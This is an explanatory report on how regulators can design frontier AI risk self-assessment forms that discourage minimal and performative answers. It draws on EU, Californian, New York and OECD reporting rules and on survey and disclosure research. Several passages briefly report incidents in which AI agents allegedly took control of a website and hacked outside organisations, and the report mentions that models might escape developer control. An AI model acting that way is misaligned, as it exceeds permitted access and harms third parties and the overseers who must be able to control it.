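# Designing frontier AI risk self-assessment forms that resist minimal and performative answers

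## What risk forms do frontier AI developers fill in, and who reads them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build for writing, programming, research and other work. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they usually base it on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the top group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The experts who drafted the EU's detailed rules for this group assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under them, according to their statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of those rules.

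The rules exist because a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or might escape its developer's control. American states call this danger "catastrophic risk." CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, puts the usual American threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU uses a broader category, "systemic risk," which can include large-scale manipulation of the public or a violation of rights even if nobody dies.

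Regulators learn about these risks mostly from the companies that create them. A developer holds the model, the test results, the incident records and any version that only its own staff use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers lack the information to assess the risk of this internal use, and concede that outsiders without access to the models can hardly verify what a developer reports. Compulsory outside testing would narrow the gap, but CSIS found lawmakers reluctant to demand it. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois made such testing mandatory. California asks only whether a developer used outside evaluators, and New York removed the requirement from its bill before it was signed. That leaves the self-assessment form, which is any questionnaire, template or portal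 on which a developer reports its own risks and safeguards to a reader outside the team.

### What the European Union asks for

The most detailed of these documents is the Safety and Security Model Report. It comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code and follows it can use that to show that it complies with the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

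Signatories give the Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI, by the time the model goes on the market. They describe the model, argue that its risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that argument would fail. They supply the results of every relevant evaluation, meaning a test of what the model can do or tends to do, and explain how they ran and scored the test. They include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. They also describe their safety measures and the limits of those measures, and attach any available reports by outside evaluators. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if events undermine the argument that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office reads the whole text except what national security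 law requires signatories to black out, and the public gets at most a summary.

The Model Report is closer to an essay than to a form, because the Code sets the topics but lets each company choose the layout and much of the level of detail. No official template seems to exist as of early December 2026, since the Commission's page on the Code lists none. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released an unofficial template for a company's general safety framework, with a section on what Model Reports contain. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) includes a detailed checklist, but it covers who inside a company is responsible for each part of risk management.

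The lack of a common layout already causes trouble for readers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by specialists in AI safety and biosecurity, found biological risk evaluations hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The specialists want a standardised format for reporting how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause biological harm. This is rare evidence about AI developers themselves, but it covers only one kind of risk and rests on expert judgement rather than experiments.

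The Commission offers a Word template for the Model Documentation Form, which covers factual questions and has little to do with risk, but it offers no template for the questions that require judgement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers use the form to record details such as the model's name and version, architecture and size, licence and intended uses, training data and energy consumption. They keep it for at least ten years. The AI Office can request it, and so can businesses that build products on the model, which should normally receive it within 14 days.

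Incident reporting is the exception, because the Commission's template for serious incidents is a true form with fields to fill in. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template to 4 November 2025. The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). A company first gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the material that shows the model's involvement, its own response and its recommendations to the authorities. A root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring can follow later. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach,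 ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, remarks that one would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, a reader may struggle to tell whether the company will fill in a missing answer later.

A template also doesn't help if the company decides that an event doesn't need to be reported. Companies now decide how, when and what to report after their AI systems break out of bounds (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, after thousands of the company's AI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident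 Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this event did not obviously meet the legal threshold. But Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

When a document falls short, the AI Office can ask for more. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that the Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It did so because it had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's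 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report to two audiences, one of which is the public. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must post a transparency report on its website with the release date, the types of output, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer, according to the National Law Review. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent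 to which outside evaluators took part, according to Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53*. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system or model card, the technical document that companies commonly publish alongside a model, can satisfy the requirement, so developers can keep the layout they already use.

The other reader is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. A large developer must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the use of frontier models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies, and companies submit them through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that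 legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential. The law also exempts the summaries from the state's Public Records Act, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a developer should disclose about the models it uses internally. For incident reports, SB 53, in the copy at Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether internal use was involved. It sets no list for the three-monthly summary, even though Cal OES justifies the law by the need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Apart from a ban on materially false or misleading statements, little stops a company from sending a page of generalities. Outsiders can't tell whether any company has done so, because the summaries are secret.

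New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the transparency reports will match California's. Large developers must also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, they must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A new office within that department will oversee the law and can make rules, so it may be able to prescribe a format for the summaries, which California's statute does not do. Some developers also answer a voluntary questionnaire under the G7's Hiroshima process.

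### One question in five formats

A regulator designing a form has to choose how to word each question. Suppose the regulator wants to know how well a model's safeguards hold up when testers pose as attackers. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers.

| Format | How the question reads | What the developer returns |
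|---|---|---|
| Open text | "Describe how well the safeguards held up under testing." | Prose of any length |
| Checklist | "Tick each kind of attack that the safeguards withstood: role-play, coded language, long conversations, retraining of the model." | Some ticks and some blanks |
| Forced choice | "For each of these four kinds of attack, did the safeguards withstand it? Answer yes or no every time." | Four explicit answers |
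| Number | "In what percentage of attempts did testers obtain a forbidden answer?" | One figure |
| Required evidence | "State how well the safeguards held up, and attach the test report with five attempts drawn at random." | A claim, plus material to check it against |

A checklist, or select-all list, looks much like a set of forced-choice questions, but its blanks are ambiguous. An unticked box may mean that the safeguards failed, that nobody ran the test, or that the person filling in the form had stopped reading. Forced choice requires an answer to every item, but with only two options, a developer that ran no test still can't say so. A third option, "not tested", would fix that.

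Existing instruments rely heavily on open text. The EU Model Report also requires evidence, namely the random samples, and lets companies give risk estimates in numbers or words. The taskforce of Code signatories has also discussed forecasts of future capabilities, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. California's incident report contains a date, two pieces of prose and one yes-or-no question about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for internal models, most of them open. One is close to the example here: "How have you stress tested your safeguards?"

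### Good answers, minimal answers and performative answers

One developer might answer the open-text version, "We tested our safeguards extensively before release, and they proved robust." Another might write, "Six outside testers spent 40 hours each trying to get forbidden chemical-weapons advice. Two succeeded, and one of their methods still works on the released version. We tested only in English. Transcripts are in Annex B."

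The second reply is under forty words long and far better than the first. Disclosure quality means how complete, specific, accurate and checkable an answer is, and whether a reader could base a decision on it. The second developer admits the failures and the untested languages, which makes the answer more complete. The numbers make it specific, and the transcripts let a reader check it. A regulator who received the first reply could only write back for more information, but one who received the second could act the same day, by asking when the company will close the remaining hole or by demanding tests in other languages.

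Accuracy is harder to judge because scorers can't verify it from the text alone. The second developer, for example, may have hired two testers and reported six. A form that prompts more detailed answers may just produce more detailed falsehoods. Checking accuracy requires an outside record, such as the transcripts or the testers' own account.

The first developer gave a minimal answer, one that meets the formal requirement with as little information as possible. A third developer might send two pages about its world-class red team, its layered defences and its deep commitment to responsible innovation, without saying what anyone tested or what happened. That is a performative answer, one meant to look responsible. It may be long and polished, but it tells the reader little about actual practice. A regulator who judged replies by length would rank it first. It also takes far longer to recognise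 as uninformative than a single empty sentence does, and specialist readers are scarce. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU Code urged the Commission in 2025 to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

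## Why do well-informed organisations give thin answers?

A frontier developer usually knows far more about its model than its risk report reveals, because its own staff ran the tests and saw the safeguards fail. Survey psychologists would say that an accurate answer takes work and people often settle for less. Economists would suspect that a thin answer is deliberate, because a company with bad results has a reason to keep quiet about them. Sociologists would say that the company writes the report mainly to look responsible, and that neither the company nor its readers expect to learn much from it.

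A regulator needs to know which of these causes is behind a thin answer, because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a shorter form helps an overworked engineer, but it also helps a company that wants to hide problems.

### The work of answering

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering a survey question into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve what they know, form a judgement and report it. The paper is about opinion surveys, but an engineer asked to "describe how well the safeguards held up under testing" has to go through the same steps. The engineer must decide what counts as a safeguard, find the results of perhaps a dozen tests, combine them into one verdict and write it down.

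Every step can go wrong. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. When asked immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. Respondents had apparently guessed that the bill was an anti-inflation measure. Survey researchers use the term "response effect" for a change in answers caused by the wording or layout of the questions rather than by a change in the facts. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, clearer wording removed the effect. Similarly, an organisation asked about "systemic risk" after several questions about hacking might answer only about hacking.

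At the retrieval step, people recall only a sample of what they know, biased towards whatever comes to mind most easily. An engineer may remember last month's spectacular failure and forget a duller one that matters more. At the reporting step, people may edit their answer to match what they said earlier or to sound more respectable.

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a theory of when people skimp on these steps. He took the word "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon. It means settling for an answer that is good enough instead of doing the work an accurate one needs. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, reproduce his formula:

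**p(satisficing) = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)**

The three a's are weights for how much each factor matters. Suppose all the weights are 1, the difficulty is 8 and the respondent's ability is 4. The result is 1 with a motivation of 2, and 2 with a motivation of 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the formula works better as an index. For a respondent with half the ability, the same drop in motivation raises the index from 2 to 4. Low motivation therefore matters most among people who already find the question hard.

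Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes the components of each factor. Difficulty depends on how hard it is to interpret the question and retrieve the information. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic and having a ready-made judgement on it. Motivation depends partly on whether the respondent cares about the topic and believes the questionnaire will have useful consequences. Staff at AI companies have plenty of ability, but it is very hard to judge whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. An engineer who doubts that anyone will read the answer also has little reason to spend a week on it.

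Krosnick distinguishes two degrees of satisficing. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly. They pick the first acceptable option on a list or agree with whatever the question asserts (acquiescence). In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgement. They give every item the same rating, say "don't know", endorse the status quo or choose at random. The likely equivalents on a risk form are "not applicable", one sentence repeated in every box, and last quarter's text with a new date.

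Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, looked for this behaviour in a national survey that asked Americans how important it was for children to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% of respondents gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Some of them may have meant it, but people with less education were more likely to do so, which fits the theory. Parents presumably cared more about the topic, yet they varied their ratings no more than people without children did. This is some evidence against the theory's claim about motivation, and some reason to doubt that safety staff will write good answers simply because they care about safety.

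Lazy answers also distorted the overall results. In the full sample, people who valued independence in children were only slightly less likely to value conformity (a correlation of −0.12). As Krosnick and Alwin removed the respondents who had barely distinguished between the qualities, the correlation strengthened to as much as −0.47. A regulator comparing companies could likewise miss a real difference if several had marked every safeguard "strong".

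Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 studies of satisficing published between 1987 and 2015. Of the 78 that examined task difficulty, 58 found a statistically significant effect on answers, as did 39 of 57 for motivation and 39 of 64 for ability. Results for acquiescence and identical ratings were more mixed, with some effects contradicting the theory. Krosnick had also expected the factors to multiply one another's effects, as in his formula, but only half of the 64 studies that could have tested for such interactions reported any. Difficulty therefore has the most consistent support, and it is also the factor a form's designer controls most directly.

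Asking people to consult their records can reduce thin answers. In *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017) found that respondents who used records gave fewer round numbers. People rounded more when questions were hard and when their ability or motivation was low.

### How a company fills in a form

A company's knowledge is spread across its staff. O'Brien notes in *A Cognitive Appraisal Methodology for Establishment Survey Questionnaires* that business surveys often need information from several people, whose roles and attitudes to the organisation influence what they report.

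In 1991 Edwards and Cantor adapted the four steps of answering a survey question to businesses. They pointed out that somebody has to create a record before anyone can look it up, and that the respondent has to choose between records and memory. The fullest account comes from Willimack and Nichols (2010), in *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*. In 1998 and 1999 US Census Bureau researchers visited 30 large companies and interviewed the staff who answered government surveys, usually for at least three hours. Willimack and Nichols added three steps that depend on the organisation, in which the company chooses who will answer, decides how much priority to give the task and, at the end, approves the release of the data.

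Companies kept the records they needed for management, regulators or accounting standards, which didn't always include what the Census Bureau wanted to know. Many had no record of which county each of their sites was in. Telecommunications and finance companies didn't divide revenue by site because they didn't manage their business that way. When records were missing, staff estimated the answer instead of leaving it blank, sometimes without the Bureau's knowledge. So a completed box doesn't prove that a company measured anything. An AI developer that never logged how many attacks its testers tried could still enter a plausible number.

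Completing a form usually involved several people. A coordinator in the finance department sent it to other units, or telephoned them for the figures and filled it in alone. These coordinators changed jobs often, and many had held theirs for two years or less. For regular surveys, all the coordinators used the previous answers as a guide. That made the figures easier to compare over time, but it also preserved old mistakes, and staff could overlook changes in the questions. The six-monthly updates in the EU and the quarterly summaries in California encourage the same habit.

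The finance staff ranked census forms fifth out of six priorities, ahead only of non-government requests. They gave more weight to mandatory surveys than to voluntary ones, and still more to regulatory filings. A frontier risk report is closer to a regulatory filing than to a census form, so a developer will probably take it more seriously than these companies took the census.

It was not uncommon for somebody senior to review the answers before the company submitted them, checking that they were complete and matched what the company had told the public. The interviews concerned statistics that the Bureau keeps confidential, and legal staff joined only some of them. Lawyers are likely to play a much bigger part in a risk report, because a regulator can use it against the company. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements may even encourage vagueness, because "we tested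 extensively" is harder to prove false than "two of six testers succeeded".

The people with the authority to approve an answer may also have little direct knowledge of the facts. *Antecedents of Survey Response Bias in Business-to-Business Services* compared how much business clients said they used a company's services with how much they actually used them. Clients with fewer employees reported their use more accurately, as did respondents lower in management, who were closer to the service. This is a reason to have the people who ran a safety test draft the answer about it, even if an executive signs the form.

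Diligent staff can also give thin answers. Willimack and Nichols describe the company staff as conscientious and well trained, and most were accountants. Their data were probably good where a question matched standard accounting concepts and the figures were easy to retrieve. AI developers have no comparable standards for safety tests, a problem GovAI's specialists encountered when they tried to compare biological risk evaluations across companies.

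### When silence pays

Inaccurate answers can look more deliberate than they are. People often tell survey researchers that they voted when they didn't, and at least some of them are probably misremembering rather than lying. Krosnick reports that warning people that they might confuse one election with another reduced the false claims. Attempts to make them comfortable with admitting that they hadn't voted did not, although embarrassment had been the usual explanation for years.

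Companies do have motives for silence, but economists have an argument that they should end up disclosing anyway. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose that testers get past the safeguards of four developers, A, B, C and D, in 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of attempts. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. The regulator knows the four figures but not which belongs to whom. If everyone stays silent, the regulator can only assume the average of 45% for each. That makes A and B look worse than they are, so they publish. The regulator now knows that the silent developers average 70%, so C publishes its 50%. Only D remains, and the regulator can work out that its figure is 90%. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked in practice, a regulator would hardly need compulsory questions.

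Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. Senders had private information and chose whether to reveal it to receivers, who then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to behave, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Unravelling stalled because senders with bad news expected receivers not to hold their silence against them.

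A regulator rarely gets such feedback and may learn what a developer left out only after an incident, if at all. But if senders respond to how they expect readers to react, the experiment also suggests a simple remedy, which is for the regulator to announce that it will treat any unexplained blank as the worst plausible result, and then do so consistently. The AI Office took a step in this direction when it judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents insufficient and demanded more.

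Unravelling can also stall when a company has an innocent reason for silence. Suppose a developer E has safeguards that fail in 20% of attempts, but its tests revealed an attack too dangerous to describe. E can't prove its figure, so it stays silent, as D does. The regulator now assumes 55% for both, which makes D look much better than it is. A company with bad results gets similar cover when its silence could mean that it is protecting trade secrets or never ran the test. A regulator can remove some of this cover by making developers state which reason applies and by letting the AI Office see what the public can't.

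Companies can also hide bad news in reports that are truthful but complicated. In another experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to tell the truth but let them choose how complicated to make their reports. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes when reading them. A long performative answer could hide bad news in the same way, even if every sentence in it were true.

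### Compliance as ceremony

A company can write an empty answer even when it has nothing to hide. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the offices, plans and procedures that society regards as proper, whether or not these help with the work. When the procedures get in the way, the organisation keeps them for show and works as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It lasts because managers and outsiders avoid looking closely and assume one another's good faith.

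Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), using a survey of 346 American organisations. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but didn't make clear what employers had to do. It emphasised procedure more than results and was weakly enforced. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices and writing anti-discrimination rules, which were visible signs of compliance. The existence of such an office doesn't show whether the employer has stopped discriminating, though its staff may push for real changes.

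Inspectors can also encourage thin answers. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors had moved from examining an organisation's work to examining its systems for controlling that work. An organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors look for. The AI equivalent is a question such as "Do you have a process for assessing catastrophic risk?" A company can truthfully answer yes even if the process has never delayed a release.

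Edelman's conditions fit frontier AI law rather well. "Systemic risk" is vague, much of the EU Code concerns procedure, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. If the answers are ceremonial, companies with quite different safety records will send similar ones, full of references to committees and principles. Much of the text will be boilerplate that could go unchanged into another organisation's form.

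This explanation is hard to test because Edelman studied offices and rules, not answers on forms, and a ceremonial document can look just like a sincere one. The most useful check is probably whether a company's answer changes when its model or test results change.

### How far this evidence applies to AI developers

About two-thirds of the studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed were split-ballot experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a question and compare the answers. Random assignment makes this good evidence about wording, but such experiments mostly involve individuals with nothing at stake. Willimack and Snijkers, in *The Business Context and Its Implications for the Survey Response Process*, warn that household survey techniques may need changes before they suit businesses, or may not work at all. Research on businesses can't fill the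 gap yet. Bavdaz (2010), in *The multidimensional integral business survey response model*, describes knowledge of what causes errors in business surveys as limited, and the 30 companies that Willimack and Nichols describe weren't a random sample.

Survey findings about unclear questions and missing records probably apply best to these forms, because someone at the developer still has to understand the questions and find the data. Findings about fatigue and the order of options apply less well, because a company can take weeks, share the work among several people and ask the regulator what a question means. Its staff can also have a language model write the prose, so a low-effort answer may be long.

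The biggest difference is that a survey respondent who admits something embarrassing loses little, while a developer that admits a failure may face an investigation. A format that makes individuals more candid could lead a company to send its draft back to its lawyers. The disclosure games are closer to the developer's situation, because their senders gained by hiding bad news. But the receivers, unlike the AI Office, couldn't demand more documents, and the senders couldn't lie.

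A survey with thousands of respondents can tolerate a few careless ones, but a regulator surveying 5 to 15 companies has to rely on each answer. Experiments on individuals are therefore a reasonable guide to which formats are worth trying on developers, but they predict the size of the effect poorly. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain when an honest answer would hurt the company.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

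A regulator can get some idea of the cause from the pattern of thin answers. If a company wants to save effort, its answers will be thin wherever the question is hard, even when a full answer would reflect well on it. If it is being strategic, it will be precise about its successes and vague about its failures, though an outside test or a later incident may reveal those failures. If companies treat the form as a formality, their answers will hardly vary from one company or one year to the next.

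Several causes may operate in the same company, and a remedy for one can worsen another. Penalties for false statements may deter lies, but they also give lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording. More questions about procedure would make the form look stricter while encouraging performative answers.

| Cause | What the regulator would see | Remedy it implies | Main risk of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
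| The question takes too much effort | Thin answers to hard questions, whether the news is good or bad | Ask narrower questions, define the terms and point to the records needed | The company leaves out whatever the narrow questions miss |
| Knowledge is scattered across the company | Estimates, gaps and text copied from the last report | Name the records in advance, and have the people who ran the tests draft the answers | Senior reviewers still remove the detail |
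| The company is hiding bad news | Precise successes and vague failures | Require an answer or a stated reason for every item, treat unexplained blanks as bad news, and check some answers | The company hides behind secrecy claims or complicated prose |
| The company is performing compliance | Similar text across companies and years, mostly about policies and committees | Ask for results and for decisions that the results changed, with evidence | The company learns to produce the evidence as another ritual |

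## What have frontier developers written when asked?

The Hiroshima AI Process has produced a public record of AI companies' answers to the same questions about risk. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, wrote a questionnaire about how organisations follow the code and launched it in February 2025. It publishes every response in full under the respondent's name.

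The first version of the OECD's form had 39 questions, most of them open, in seven sections that covered topics from risk evaluation and security to labelling AI-generated content. The OECD set no page limit and let each organisation decide how much detail to give. By late November 2025 it had received 24 responses. Five came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rest included nine from Japanese companies, one from a German consultancy and one from a South Korean preparatory school. The OECD's list of 2025 submitters doesn't include Meta, Mistral AI or xAI.

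### What the first 24 responses contained

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues analysed the 24 responses for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They also collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI and interviewed people involved in designing and using the questionnaire. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the analysts has since moved to Amazon's cloud business, but the findings are not favourable to the large developers.

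The responses ranged from 9 to 60 pages. In the list that Bogen and colleagues compiled, Microsoft's was the longest, OpenAI's was 30 pages, Google's 28, the school's 14 and Anthropic's 10. The lengths varied partly because about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. About a third also referred readers back to their own earlier answers.

Some developers used links to add detail to a full answer, but others gave a link instead of an answer. Asked how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development, Anthropic replied, "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub", which is part of its website. By contrast, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a neighbouring question, on how the company classifies risks, in prose. OpenAI explained that it scores each model's capabilities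 and the risk that remains after safeguards, and that it requires further safeguards for models with a "High" capability score.

Anthropic's website may well contain more than the company would have written on a form, but the reader has to work out which passage answers the question. If the company later changes the page, readers may not be able to tell what its answer was in 2025.

The organisations differed on what to describe. Thirteen wrote about company-wide policy, ten combined policy with details of particular models, and one took a more model-specific approach. Several marked questions "not applicable". TELUS Digital did so for multiple sections because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. That answer is short but useful, because the reader learns why the rest is blank.

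A more serious fault was that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so readers usually couldn't tell how well the models had done.

Some large developers wrote at length about their institutions and procedures but stayed vague about how these worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information" and steer readers towards documents they manage themselves. Many smaller developers answered in detail about testing, where they had expertise, but said little about governance. The large companies had the staff to give better answers, so lack of ability can't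 explain their vagueness. They may have wanted to save effort, since the documents they linked to already existed, or they may have been cautious about rivals and regulators.

### Questions that a company can answer with "yes"

Bogen and colleagues blame the questions as well as the companies. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without describing anything. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but gave little detail about how they obscured personal information in training data.

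In the first section of the OECD's blank form, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, respondents explain how they classify risks, what practices they use to find them and how they test their systems. They also answer yes or no on whether they use incident reports to identify risks, and state whether they use quantitative or qualitative metrics "and if yes, with what caveats" (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). The OECD doesn't request the figures themselves in the metrics item, so it is partly responsible for the shortage of numbers.

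Better wording might not have produced fuller answers. Anthropic answered the yes-or-no question about incident reports with a bare "Yes", but it also gave a minimal answer, a link, to the testing question, which began with "Describe". One company's replies can't show how much the wording mattered, and neither can the Brookings analysis, because every organisation received the same form. Only a split-ballot experiment could separate the effect of the wording from the companies' habits.

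Bogen and colleagues recommend mixing structured and open questions, giving worked examples of good answers, and adding more specific follow-up questions. One follow-up would cover who has authority to decide in a high-risk situation and how staff bring a problem to them. Another would cover at which stages of a model's development staff identify and approve risks.

The OECD's checks don't discourage thin answers. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff verify that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't assess the substance of the answers. A "yes", a "not applicable" or a working link can therefore pass. Submitters attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD can remove from its website any organisation it finds has given false information, though somebody else would probably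 have to discover the falsehood first.

Frontier developers wrote these responses for public release, and the OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential information. A developer writing privately to the EU's AI Office could disclose much more, so the Hiroshima responses may understate what developers would tell a regulator. But these companies chose to take part, and a developer that would rather not answer might write even less if required to.

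### Should anyone compare or score the answers?

The OECD kept the form loose because a rigid questionnaire designed for OpenAI would make little sense to a telecoms operator, and a question that doesn't fit the company can produce a misleading answer. A broad definition of advanced AI also allowed companies that work with small language models to take part.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article on the OECD's website, draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 submitters. Many of these companies considered the internal work of coordinating departments and clarifying roles to prepare a response just as valuable as the published report. Outside readers benefit from this work only if the clearer roles lead to clearer answers.

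The same freedom left companies unsure how much to disclose. They were also writing for very different readers, from regulators and business customers to students looking for jobs, and text written to suit all of them is likely to be general. Bogen and colleagues heard that deciding what to include could take long enough to deter some companies altogether.

Researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that simple rankings would discourage participation and turn the reports into a competition to look good. Submitters also argued that ranking could penalise honesty, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

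That last argument has some merit. Suppose a scorer awards marks for each safeguard that seems to work. A company that admits that two of its six testers got past its safeguards could score lower than one that merely mentions a testing programme. If the scorer marked disclosure quality instead, the admission would raise the company's score. The submitters also had an interest in the outcome because they would be ranked. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist comparisons that expose gaps in their practices. They add that without comparison, outsiders can't easily tell which companies have stronger practices, so a good company earns little credit for taking part.

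A regulator mostly doesn't need to worry about participation. The AI Office has legal powers over a small number of large developers, and it doesn't need a form that also suits a school. However, companies may be less honest with a regulator, because it can impose worse consequences than a low mark.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role, according to the OECD (2026). That should reduce the number of "not applicable" answers. The new form also covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and lets organisations cite tools from an OECD catalogue.

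The biggest change in format is that several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, explains that readers can see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. This follows the advice to mix structured and open questions. But the OECD's launch announcement doesn't mention a separate field for planned measures or a request for test results, two of the main gaps in the first round.

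The OECD also wanted the form to be quick. During the pilot, its *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that an organisation would need about three to four hours. That would allow five or six minutes for each question on a 39-question form, which is enough time to tick boxes and paste links but hardly enough to collect test results from several teams.

A company can save time by reusing what it has written for the EU, but it would have to remove anything confidential before publishing the text. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new form with the AI Act and its Code of Practice in June 2026. It found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Of those, 58% had strong or partial alignment, or a little under half of all the questions.

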